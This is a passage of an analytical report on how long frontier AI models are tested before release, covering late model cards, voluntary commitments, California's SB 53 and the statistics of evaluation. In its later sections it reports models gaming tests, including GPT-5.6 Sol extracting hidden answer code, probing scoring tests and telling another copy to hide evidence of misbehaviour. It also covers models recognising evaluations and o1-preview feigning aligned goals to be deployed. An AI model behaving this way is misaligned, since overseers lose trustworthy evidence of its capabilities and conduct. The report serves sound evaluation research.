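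OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in a statement reported in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He listed the steps OpenAI had taken since July, including strengthening safeguards and publishing technical and independent reports.

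The lawsuit could produce better evidence about testing time than the press has. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. The office complains that the company has sent mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal records and can question named employees under oath. Those records might show when each team received a model and when it had to finish testing it.

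## Model cards published after launch

California's lawsuit could take years to make OpenAI's internal records public. Until then, outsiders learn most of what they know about a model's testing from its system card or model card, which several developers have published weeks after releasing the model. The delay is how long people used the model before outsiders could examine the company's evidence that it was safe.

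### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no safety document with it. On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) noted that the model still had no card a week later.

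Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The card has a cover and seven numbered pages, so TIME's count of eight pages is correct. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, give six, possibly because they left out the cover and the last page, which holds little more than a short list of safety measures.

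Most of the card described the model's design and benchmark scores. Google listed the kinds of safety tests it had run but gave no results from those done under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The only safety figures came from five automated tests that compared the model with Gemini 1.5 Pro on measures such as how often it broke content rules and the tone of its refusals. Readers could not tell from the card whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon" and did not mention outside testers.

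Google published a fuller version on 28 April, 34 days after release. According to TIME, it ran to 17 pages and reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google revised the card again on 9 May to cover a newer version of the model. In this revision of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google explains that its framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards, and alert thresholds well below them. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels but passed the alert threshold for one, which concerns cutting the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within a few months. It said it was testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

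Google did not date any of these tests. In the April card it wrote that its evaluations, including those under the Frontier Safety Framework, took place "prior to release". The May card omits those three words from the same sentence. This may be ordinary editing, but another passage in the May card raises a question about the dates. Google wrote that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Under Google's policy, if one model stays below the alert thresholds, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next round of testing will reach the critical level. Google could therefore launch a model mainly on the strength of its predecessor's results and finish testing the new one afterwards. The spokesperson's statement of 2 April is compatible with this, because it mentioned development and assurance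 evaluations, which the April card lists separately from the framework's tests.

Some of the figures in the May card come from after the launch. In April, Google reported that the model broke the company's content rules in text 3.6 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. In May, the figure for the same model was 7 points, because Google had changed the tests. It also updated the deception results using new versions of the deception tests. A card published weeks after launch can therefore mix evidence the company had when it decided to release the model with evidence it gathered later, and readers can't tell which is which unless the company dates its tests.

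In the May card, Google mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them or giving their results. Google's own staff did no open-ended assessment of whether the model could help with chemical weapons, and Google said the outside testers covered chemistry. In August the company told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI and with "external experts" including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. UK AISI received the model only after its release on 25 March, so it had zero days to test it before release. Google did not say when the others received it.

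### The promises made in Seoul

Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ten months before it released the model. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* dates the agreement to 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul, and lists 16 signatories. TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, both wrongly place the summit in February.

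On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google of breaking these commitments. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", and criticised the first card for lacking detail about outside testing. They also objected that Google had refused to confirm whether UK AISI had taken part. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary.

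The commitments are voluntary, and three of them bear on this dispute. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* quotes two:

- Commitment I is to "assess the risks posed by their frontier models" before deploying them, and to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate".
- Commitment VIII is to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" are involved in assessing the risks.

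The companies also promised to be open with the public about how they evaluate safety. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". In those cases, they are still expected to give fuller details to trusted bodies such as governments, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

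PauseAI argues that Google violated the spirit of Commitment I and explicitly broke Commitment VIII. The first charge is hard to prove. Commitment I covers risk assessment but sets no deadline for publishing the results, so a late card does not breach it if Google ran adequate tests before release. The words "as appropriate" also let a company decide that it needs no outside results. PauseAI treats the card's lateness, and the absence of any mention of external testing, as a sign that the assessment before release fell short. That is possible, but the card's date alone can't establish it.

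The case that Google broke Commitment VIII is stronger. Fortune asked Google in April whether government institutes had tested the model, and Google didn't answer. The company confirmed UK AISI's involvement only when TIME was preparing its article, which appeared 157 days after the release. Commitment VIII has no deadline either, so Google could argue that it eventually complied. But a promise to explain who tested a model is of little use if the company can keep it whenever it likes, and most people who read the commitments in 2024 would probably have expected an explanation around launch.

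Google rejected the accusation. A spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those from Seoul, and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". The spokesperson described the checks as part of Google's "development process", so a reader could easily assume that UK AISI had tested the model before release.

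Google had made similar promises before Seoul. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish a report, including safety evaluation results, for every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. Nolan and Kahn think this pledge almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. In October 2023, Google also committed to a G7 code of conduct that includes public reporting of a system's capabilities and limitations. The passages Nolan and Kahn quote from these two pledges don't set a deadline.

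The parliamentarians asked Google to commit to a timetable for its safety reports and to name the government bodies and independent organisations that test each model, "along with the exact testing timelines". With those timelines, outsiders could have checked how much of the evidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro existed on 25 March.

### Whether an "experimental" model has been launched

Google justified the missing card by arguing that the model had not fully launched. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". As TIME summarises her explanation, Google makes an experimental model available in a limited way, improves it using feedback, and then publishes a card at the production launch describing safety tests it has already run. But by the time she spoke, Google had offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to all of its hundreds of millions of free users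 and had written on X that it wanted to get the model to more people "asap".

Whether the card was late depends on which date counts as the launch. It came out 22 days after the public could first use the model, but before the general release of the Gemini 2.5 series, which Google described in the April card as still to come.

The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. For misuse by the public, this is the more sensible definition, because calling a release a preview does not stop someone from using it to get help with a cyberattack. There is still a reasonable case for treating early releases differently. Google placed some limits on how people could use the preview, and the model was still changing, so a detailed card might soon have been out of date. Google did have to revise the card on 9 May for the newer version. This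 case would be more convincing for a release to a few hundred selected testers, whom a company can identify and cut off.

Kahn and Nolan report that Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, offered two explanations for the results missing from the first card. He thought their absence suggested Google "hadn't finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model", but that Google might instead have finished testing and adopted a policy of withholding results until every user had the model. Google published a fuller card 12 days later, which fits both explanations, since 12 days is enough time to run some tests or to get existing results approved for publication.

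Google also told Fortune that it would publish a more complete safety report only "once per model family". Bankston worried that this would leave out specialised versions, such as those trained further for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. For the revised version covered in its 9 May update, Google repeated some of the cybersecurity tests, because the earlier version had crossed the alert threshold in that area, but relied on the earlier version's results for biological weapons, AI research and deception. This allowed Google to publish quickly, but most of the evidence came from the earlier version.

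### Other late or missing cards

OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025. The company said it had done "rigorous safety testing" but, according to TIME, published its safety report 22 days after the release. The delay was the same length as Google's. In 2024, OpenAI had published GPT-4o's system card 87 days after launch.

OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. Better benchmark results don't establish that the stronger models had passed safety tests and were at least as capable as GPT-4.1 at every dangerous task, and OpenAI's argument depends on both. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, in which OpenAI's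 own tests had found some risk, though below the level that would have blocked release. Without a report, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025. TIME reported on 29 August that the company had still not published a safety report for it, which makes the delay at least 29 days.

Meta released Llama 4 in the same spring that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta published its model card promptly, but the card was about as brief as Google's first one, and safety researchers criticised it on the same grounds.

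### Publication rules in 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that such a company must publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessment results. A company that fails to publish a required document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

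A delay like Google's 22 days would therefore now be a legal problem in California if the release counted as deployment. None of the Act's main obligations listed by National Law Review sets a minimum length for the testing that the report describes. Large developers must also publish their own framework for managing catastrophic risks and, every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The public doesn't necessarily see those summaries, but they give officials some information about models that may not have been released.

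*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea behind California's law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to check those companies' claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The paper also says that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models, so for now the state is better placed to notice a missing report than to judge whether the tests in a published one were good enough.

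A company that signs the European Code of Practice commits to giving the EU's AI Office a report on the model and its risks by the time it places the model on the market. The full report may be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company provides an interim report without delay. Google's first public card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which predates the Code, came out 16 business days after launch. The Code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It sets no deadline for the summary, so a company could comply and still have published nothing by launch day.

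The interim report is sensible because a company that must publish everything on the day of release has a reason to cut testing short so that staff can finish writing. METR's reports on OpenAI's models show that writing and review can take several days of a short testing window. With an interim report, the regulator gets the main findings at launch and the company has time to document them properly.

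OpenAI's launches in 2026 led to a dispute about what a model card must contain. The company published a safety overview when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Eleven days later, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. In May OpenAI had published the framework that the law requires, in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for the June preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra don't include these tiers.

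OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It said that its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had rated Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, was the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explained how its practices match legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework does not assess loss of control, the risk that the attack on Hugging Face had made most pressing. SB 53 requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI might answer that it promised to assign the tiers, not to print them in its system cards, but then outsiders could not check that it had assigned them.

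### The gaps compared

For each launch, the table shows the time from the first public release to the developer's first safety document. A dash means the accounts above don't include that detail.

| Model | Launch | First safety document | Gap in days | What the first version lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 | Dates for each phase of outside testing |
| Deep research | February 2025 | February or March 2025 | 22 | – |
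| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | Results on dangerous capabilities; any mention of outside testers |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned | – | No document |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | 0 or 1 | Length of Apollo's and Pattern Labs' tests |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | None by 29 August 2025 | At least 29 | – |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 | – |
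| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 | Risk tiers; length of any testing |

The gap between a model's launch and the publication of its card doesn't reliably show how long the model was tested. GPT-4o has the longest measured gap, yet outside testers started work on it more than two months before launch. OpenAI published the o3 card almost immediately after launch, although METR described its time with that model as relatively short. A company can have a card ready on launch day after three days of testing, particularly if the tests are automated and it has a template from its previous model.

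For 34 days after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, nobody outside the company could compare its assurances with detailed published results. Independent researchers could test the public version, but they couldn't look for mistakes in Google's tests or see which risks Google had left for others to test. If they had found a serious fault when the fuller model card appeared, Google could have withdrawn the model or added safeguards, but people had already been using it for almost five weeks.

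## Measurements of what more testing time reveals

Evaluators with short testing windows have often said that more time would have improved their results. Nobody appears to have tested this by giving comparable teams the same model for different lengths of time and comparing what they found. Charnock and colleagues argue that longer windows are more likely to uncover hidden abilities, but they support this with reasoning and evaluators' remarks about being short of time.

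Researchers have better measurements of the work that extra time would allow. Testers could repeat each test more times, let each run last longer, improve the tools and prompts they give the model, or read more carefully what it did. Researchers have studied all of these, but usually without recording how many days the work took.

### More runs

A model can pass a test once and fail it the next time, so testers repeat their tests. If a model fails each independent run with probability *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For more than about 30 runs, 3/*n* is close enough.

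| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that this many runs would reveal a 1-in-100 failure | Time needed, one run after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10% | 18 days |
| 300 | 1% | 95% | 1.5 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Over 99.9% | 15 years |

The last column assumes 42.6 hours per run, the median for GPT-6 Astra on UK AISI's simulated company network, Zero Energy.

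A model that fails a quarter of the time could still pass ten test runs in a row. Even after 3,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 failures in a million uses.

Small numbers of attempts also make successes hard to interpret. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a corporate network, called The Last Ones, that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. One success establishes that the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often it would. UK AISI would need about 320 attempts to estimate a 30% success rate to within five percentage points.

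UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of the same model, tested later, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between their results more than a third of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the older one had never completed. If the older one also had ten attempts, its true success rate could have been as high as 26%.

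UK AISI got more information from its few attempts by counting completed steps. The older checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. A pass-or-fail score would have been the same for an attempt that stopped at step 31 as for one that stopped at step 2.

Testers can avoid most of the delay in the table by starting many runs at once. In principle, 300 simultaneous runs would take a few days, but the developer's systems have to be able to handle them. OpenAI's *o1 system card* reports that problems with the speed of access made one of METR's comparisons of o1-preview imprecise. Cost is a smaller obstacle for a single task. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an average of about $10 for a long attempt at a cyber task, so 300 attempts would cost roughly $3,000, and 300 attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $210,000.

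Parallel runs don't help if the test is unlike the situation that testers care about. The network in The Last Ones had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm, so UK AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. A thousand more attempts would have given a precise success rate for an undefended network, but the institute needed a different test to learn about defended ones, such as Zero Energy, which it built later.

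### Longer runs

Testers usually limit how many tokens, or word fragments, a model can read and write during a task. The limit keeps costs down and makes results comparable, but a model that reaches it may have been about to succeed.

In 2024, METR found that agents built on GPT-4o improved little when given a larger budget. By March 2026, UK AISI and the security firm Irregular had found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and the models solved about 8% of its tasks only after using more than 10 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. The samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to give precise success rates.

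A higher token limit can change a headline result considerably. UK AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, defined as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the best models from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain, because in May the longest task in the suite would have taken an expert 12 hours, and AISI had warned that without the lower limit the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. It is much clearer that models do better with more tokens. No model completed The Last Ones until it had at least 30 million.

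Low token limits affect long tasks most. AISI found that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task a person could finish in a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. A low limit therefore keeps evaluators from seeing whether a model can do the long, complicated tasks that worry them most, even if it does well on everything shorter.

The gains are smaller outside cybersecurity and vary by task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared usual token limits with much larger ones. On difficult mathematics problems, increasing the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average. The average gain was similar on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, when the limit increased from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. On medical conversations,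 the extra tokens added only 0.3 points. The gains on mathematics and expert questions varied widely between models, and the mathematics result comes from only 12 problems.

The gain from allowing more tokens also depends on the starting limit. On two software engineering benchmarks, AISI reports an improvement of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. But testers already allow up to about 7 million tokens on one benchmark and 16 million on the other, and McFadyen and colleagues found that exceeding those limits added at most 1.3 points.

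McFadyen and colleagues also tested whether several short attempts could replace one long one. Splitting the same total budget into ten attempts raised the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On command-line tasks, ten short attempts did better than one long attempt only once the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens. On the mathematics problems, the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

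A complete round of testing therefore takes at least as long as the longest run that still improves a model's results. If new models keep benefiting from longer runs, testers will fit fewer rounds into a week, unless the models also get faster. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, needed about a third of GPT-6 Astra's time per run on Zero Energy.

For most tests, though, raising the token limit adds hours or a few days of computing, so even a tester with one week has little reason to rely only on a low limit. The short window becomes a problem when a long run exposes a fault in the test and the staff have to start again.

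### Better elicitation

Testers often find that a model failed for a trivial reason, such as not understanding how to call a tool. METR (2024) distinguishes "spurious" failures, which testers could easily fix, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. Only real failures count as evidence that a model lacks a capability.

METR applied these definitions to 152 failed runs by GPT-4o. It classified 68 as real failures and 78 as spurious ones that general improvements to the agent would probably fix. The other six seemed fixable with task-specific changes. More than half of the failures were therefore weak evidence of what GPT-4o was unable to do.

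In its *autonomy evals guide*, METR hoped that a small team could reach its recommended level of elicitation within a month, once the team had set up its equipment and had experience with these evaluations. A month is close to the European Code's 20 business days, but it was only a hope, and it leaves out the time needed to build the tests. METR also warned that finding and correcting failures could take a lot of labour, and that a tester who dismisses a real failure as spurious will overestimate the model.

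The o1-preview evaluation of September 2024 shows that a little of this work can change the results a lot. METR had access to the model for six days, after about a week with an earlier version. With a basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than models already public. It struggled to use tools and to respond properly when something went wrong, although it seemed better than public models at making plans and writing code in a single step.

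METR then adapted the scaffold slightly, for instance by having the agent choose among several options at each step. With these changes, o1-preview performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model METR had tested. The changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, which suggests that the basic scaffold had suited o1-preview particularly badly. According to OpenAI, METR thought that only a small proportion of the remaining failures reflected fundamental limits, and expected more computing power or a little fine-tuning to raise the results further.

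If METR had stopped after its first scores, it would have reported that the model was weaker than those already on the market. After a few days of adjustments, the model no longer scored below them. The evaluation doesn't show what a third or fourth week would have added, because METR's access ended while the results were still improving.

The results of safeguard tests also depend on how much effort testers put into adapting their attacks. OpenAI reran jailbreaks that people had written against earlier versions, and o1-preview generally resisted them better. But when an automated system kept revising requests that the model had refused, o1-preview resisted only 44% of the time. Rerunning old attacks is quick, but it can overstate how well a safeguard would resist someone who keeps trying.

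Extra help can also make a test less realistic. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam. The models' final score was about twice their first score when they were told whether each answer was correct, and about 1.4 times their first score when they were not. An attacker writing code can often find out immediately whether it works, but someone following a model's advice on an open-ended scientific question may have no such check.

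### Reading the transcripts

Testers have to decide what each run shows, and sometimes that decision matters more than the number of runs. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced three estimates of the model's 50% time horizon from the same data:

| How METR counted runs in which the model cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
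| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests METR would use to score it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

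Each way of counting runs in which the model cheated has a drawback. Treating them as failures may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Treating them as successes assumes that the model could have done the work without the loophole. Discarding them avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

With more time, METR could have closed the loopholes, changed the instructions and run the tasks again. It believes prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Repeating the unchanged tasks might have produced a few attempts at the long tasks without cheating and narrowed the middle estimate, but METR would still have had to decide how to count the attempts that involved cheating.

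METR's own tests did not settle whether GPT-5.6 Sol was significantly beyond the state of the art. METR nevertheless concluded that it was not, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion therefore depended partly on how reliable OpenAI's scores were.

Cheating affected METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max less than its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol seven months later. Counting confirmed cases of cheating as failures lowered the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max estimate by about an hour, and METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes for that model. The highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than 20 times the lowest.

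Automated monitors can speed up the reading. METR's *june august 2025 progress report* (2025) describes experiments in which models received clues to the answer. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, its reasoning almost always contained enough information for a monitor to detect that it had used the clue. This is encouraging for detecting complicated forms of cheating, which usually require written reasoning, but less so for detecting behaviour that a model can manage without it.

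A larger sample reduces random error, but not errors caused by an inaccurate monitor or artificial prompts. OpenAI used another model to monitor 102,443 o1-preview responses for deception, and it flagged 811 (0.79%). With that many responses, random variation adds only about 0.05 percentage points of uncertainty either way. But the monitor had been right only 92% of the time on a small set of known examples, so it could have missed many deceptive responses. OpenAI also used artificial prompts instead of real conversations.

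### Tests that the model recognises

The calculation for clean runs assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but recognises every test and never misbehaves in one. Then 3,000 test runs will all be clean, and the calculation will give an upper bound of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. More runs would push the bound even further below the true rate.

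METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, partly because of this problem. Charnock and colleagues point out that Apollo had raised a similar concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rate of deception might have reflected its awareness of being tested.

Apollo used a different design in its tests of o1-preview. It gave the model a goal that conflicted with its developers' goals, then ran two versions of the same scenario. The model found evidence in one version that its developers would deploy it only if it complied with their goals, and in the other that they had already deployed it with little oversight. Nothing else changed between the versions, so a difference in behaviour would suggest that the model was adjusting to whether anyone was checking.

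Apollo found that o1-preview sometimes pretended to share its developers' goals in order to be deployed. The scenario strongly encouraged the model to pursue its own goal, so the result shows that it could behave this way but doesn't measure how often it would in ordinary use. Comparing the two versions of the scenario is also less reliable with newer models, because a model that recognises both as tests may behave well in both.

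### Problems that surfaced later

Some of the best-documented problems that appeared after formal testing, or outside it, involve OpenAI's models in 2026.

OpenAI's staff found some of these failures by using the long-running model that posted benchmark results on GitHub. Repeating the company's existing evaluations for another month would probably not have revealed them. OpenAI needed tests with longer tasks and more realistic access to tools. It would first have had to realise that it needed such tests, and then take the time to build them.

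OpenAI found problems with GPT-5.6 Sol by monitoring its own internal use of the model. According to METR, the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR's self-contained software tasks probably gave the model few opportunities to do this, so more time with those tasks would have been less useful than the incident reports, which OpenAI chose to share. METR considered it a reassuring sign about OpenAI's monitoring that the company had caught and disclosed the behaviour.

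The attack on Hugging Face came in July 2026, after METR had published its report. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved. METR had already found that the model exploited faults in test environments more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic scaffold, so the general tendency was known. The report does not describe a test of whether the model would attack outside systems to get the answers, and more runs of METR's software tasks would mainly have produced more examples of cheating within those tasks.

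In the test that OpenAI later based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to cheat 56% of the time. At that rate, four independent runs would have had a 96% chance of revealing the problem.

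## What safety argument each length of testing can support

The time a tester needs depends on the claim the tests have to support. If a model breaks into a well-defended network on the first afternoon, the tester can report that it has this ability and stop. Showing that a model can't do it takes longer, because the tester also has to rule out that the model failed only because of how it was asked.

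Where the developer intends to use the model also matters. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie a safety case to "a given context", so evidence strong enough for a small trial may be too weak for a public launch. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts applying a model to certain real-world tasks as deployment. Under that definition, a company may need a safety case for its own staff's use of a model before it releases the model to customers.

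### The steps of an inability argument

An inability argument starts with a specific threat, including who would do what with the model and what harm would follow. The tester then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the threat becomes realistic. The tests must match the threat closely enough that a model that fails them would also fail at the real task. The tester must also get the model's best performance on the tests, or its failures will be weak evidence of inability. Finally, the result must fall short of the threshold by some margin, because after release users will find better ways to use the model and the developer will keep improving it.

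Pattern Labs made a short argument of this kind about GPT-5 and cyberattacks, which OpenAI summarises in the model's system card. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. Because it failed the hard ones, Pattern Labs concluded that it would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker and could not run a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. The conclusion is about a specific threat and includes a threshold, but it rests on only four hard challenges, and the summary gives no margin.

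Elicitation is often the weakest step. An inability argument needs an upper bound on capability, but OpenAI warns in the same card that its cyber results are probably lower bounds, since better tools could raise them substantially. GPT-5 could not complete any of OpenAI's five simulated network attacks without hints, while a smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, completed one of them in 2 of 30 attempts. OpenAI thought this was probably because the two models construct solutions differently, with the larger one typically stopping sooner. If so, GPT-5's score of zero may partly reflect how long it kept trying.

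Testers can do much of this work before the model exists:

| Step | Work possible in advance | Work that needs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Almost all of it | Adding a threat if the model does something unexpected |
| Capability threshold | Almost all of it | – |
| Tests that stand for the threat | Building tests and trying them on people and older models | Checking that the model doesn't recognise them, cheat on them or find them too easy |
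| Elicitation | Building a general scaffold | Adapting tools and prompts, reading failed runs, fine-tuning |
| Margin | Forecasting from the results of earlier models | Measuring how far the model falls short |

A well-prepared evaluator can therefore spend most of a short window on elicitation and on checking the tests.

Developers cannot always use the inability argument. On SecureBio's virology test, GPT-5 scored 41.4%, against 22.6% for human experts. OpenAI treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and argued from its safeguards instead. It claimed that users could not get past the safeguards to cause severe harm, that the company would detect and respond to any remaining misuse, and that its security would help prevent theft of an unrestricted copy of the model. More tests of the model's virology knowledge would not strengthen any of these claims, so testers would need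 time to attack the safeguards.

### Three weeks with GPT-5

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 covered all five steps in about three weeks. METR considered three threats: that the model might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, that it might mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage AI development, and that it might manage "rogue replication", which means getting and keeping the resources to run independently of humans.

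Only the research threat has a numerical threshold, a tenfold speed-up. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, it gave a reason to think this threshold was far off. Someone has to review, correct and understand the code that an AI system writes. If that takes a fraction *r* of the time a person would have needed to write the code, the speed-up can't exceed 1/*r*, even if the AI writes instantly. METR thought *r* was probably above 10% for at least some work, which would keep the speed-up on that work below tenfold. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require AI systems that do nearly all the engineering with little oversight.

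METR mainly tested GPT-5 on its suite of software tasks. The model's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes (95% interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes), compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. The tasks were getting easy for GPT-5, but METR found at least seven that it never completed because of what seemed to be real limitations.

Good performance on such tasks doesn't translate directly into useful work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19% longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR took this as a reason to treat its benchmark results as rough upper bounds on what models can do in practice.

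METR used an automated monitor to check 789 GPT-5 runs for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose, and found no clear evidence that it was. METR's staff then read some of the model's reasoning. In some runs, the model identified that it was being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run, it correctly identified the exact task and named METR.

METR concluded that all three threats were unlikely, and that this would probably still be true after one more improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. That improvement multiplied the time horizon by 1.5, so another would raise it to a little under 3 hours 25 minutes. In November METR wrote that even a 20-hour horizon was below the level it considered necessary for a catastrophe through AI research or rogue replication. Twenty hours is almost nine times GPT-5's horizon, so the margin METR had claimed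 covered only a small part of the gap.

METR could not have reached this conclusion from the tests alone. According to the system card, OpenAI assured METR that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning
- it had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume
- it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results
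- it knew of no internal tools or elicitation methods that would drastically improve performance.

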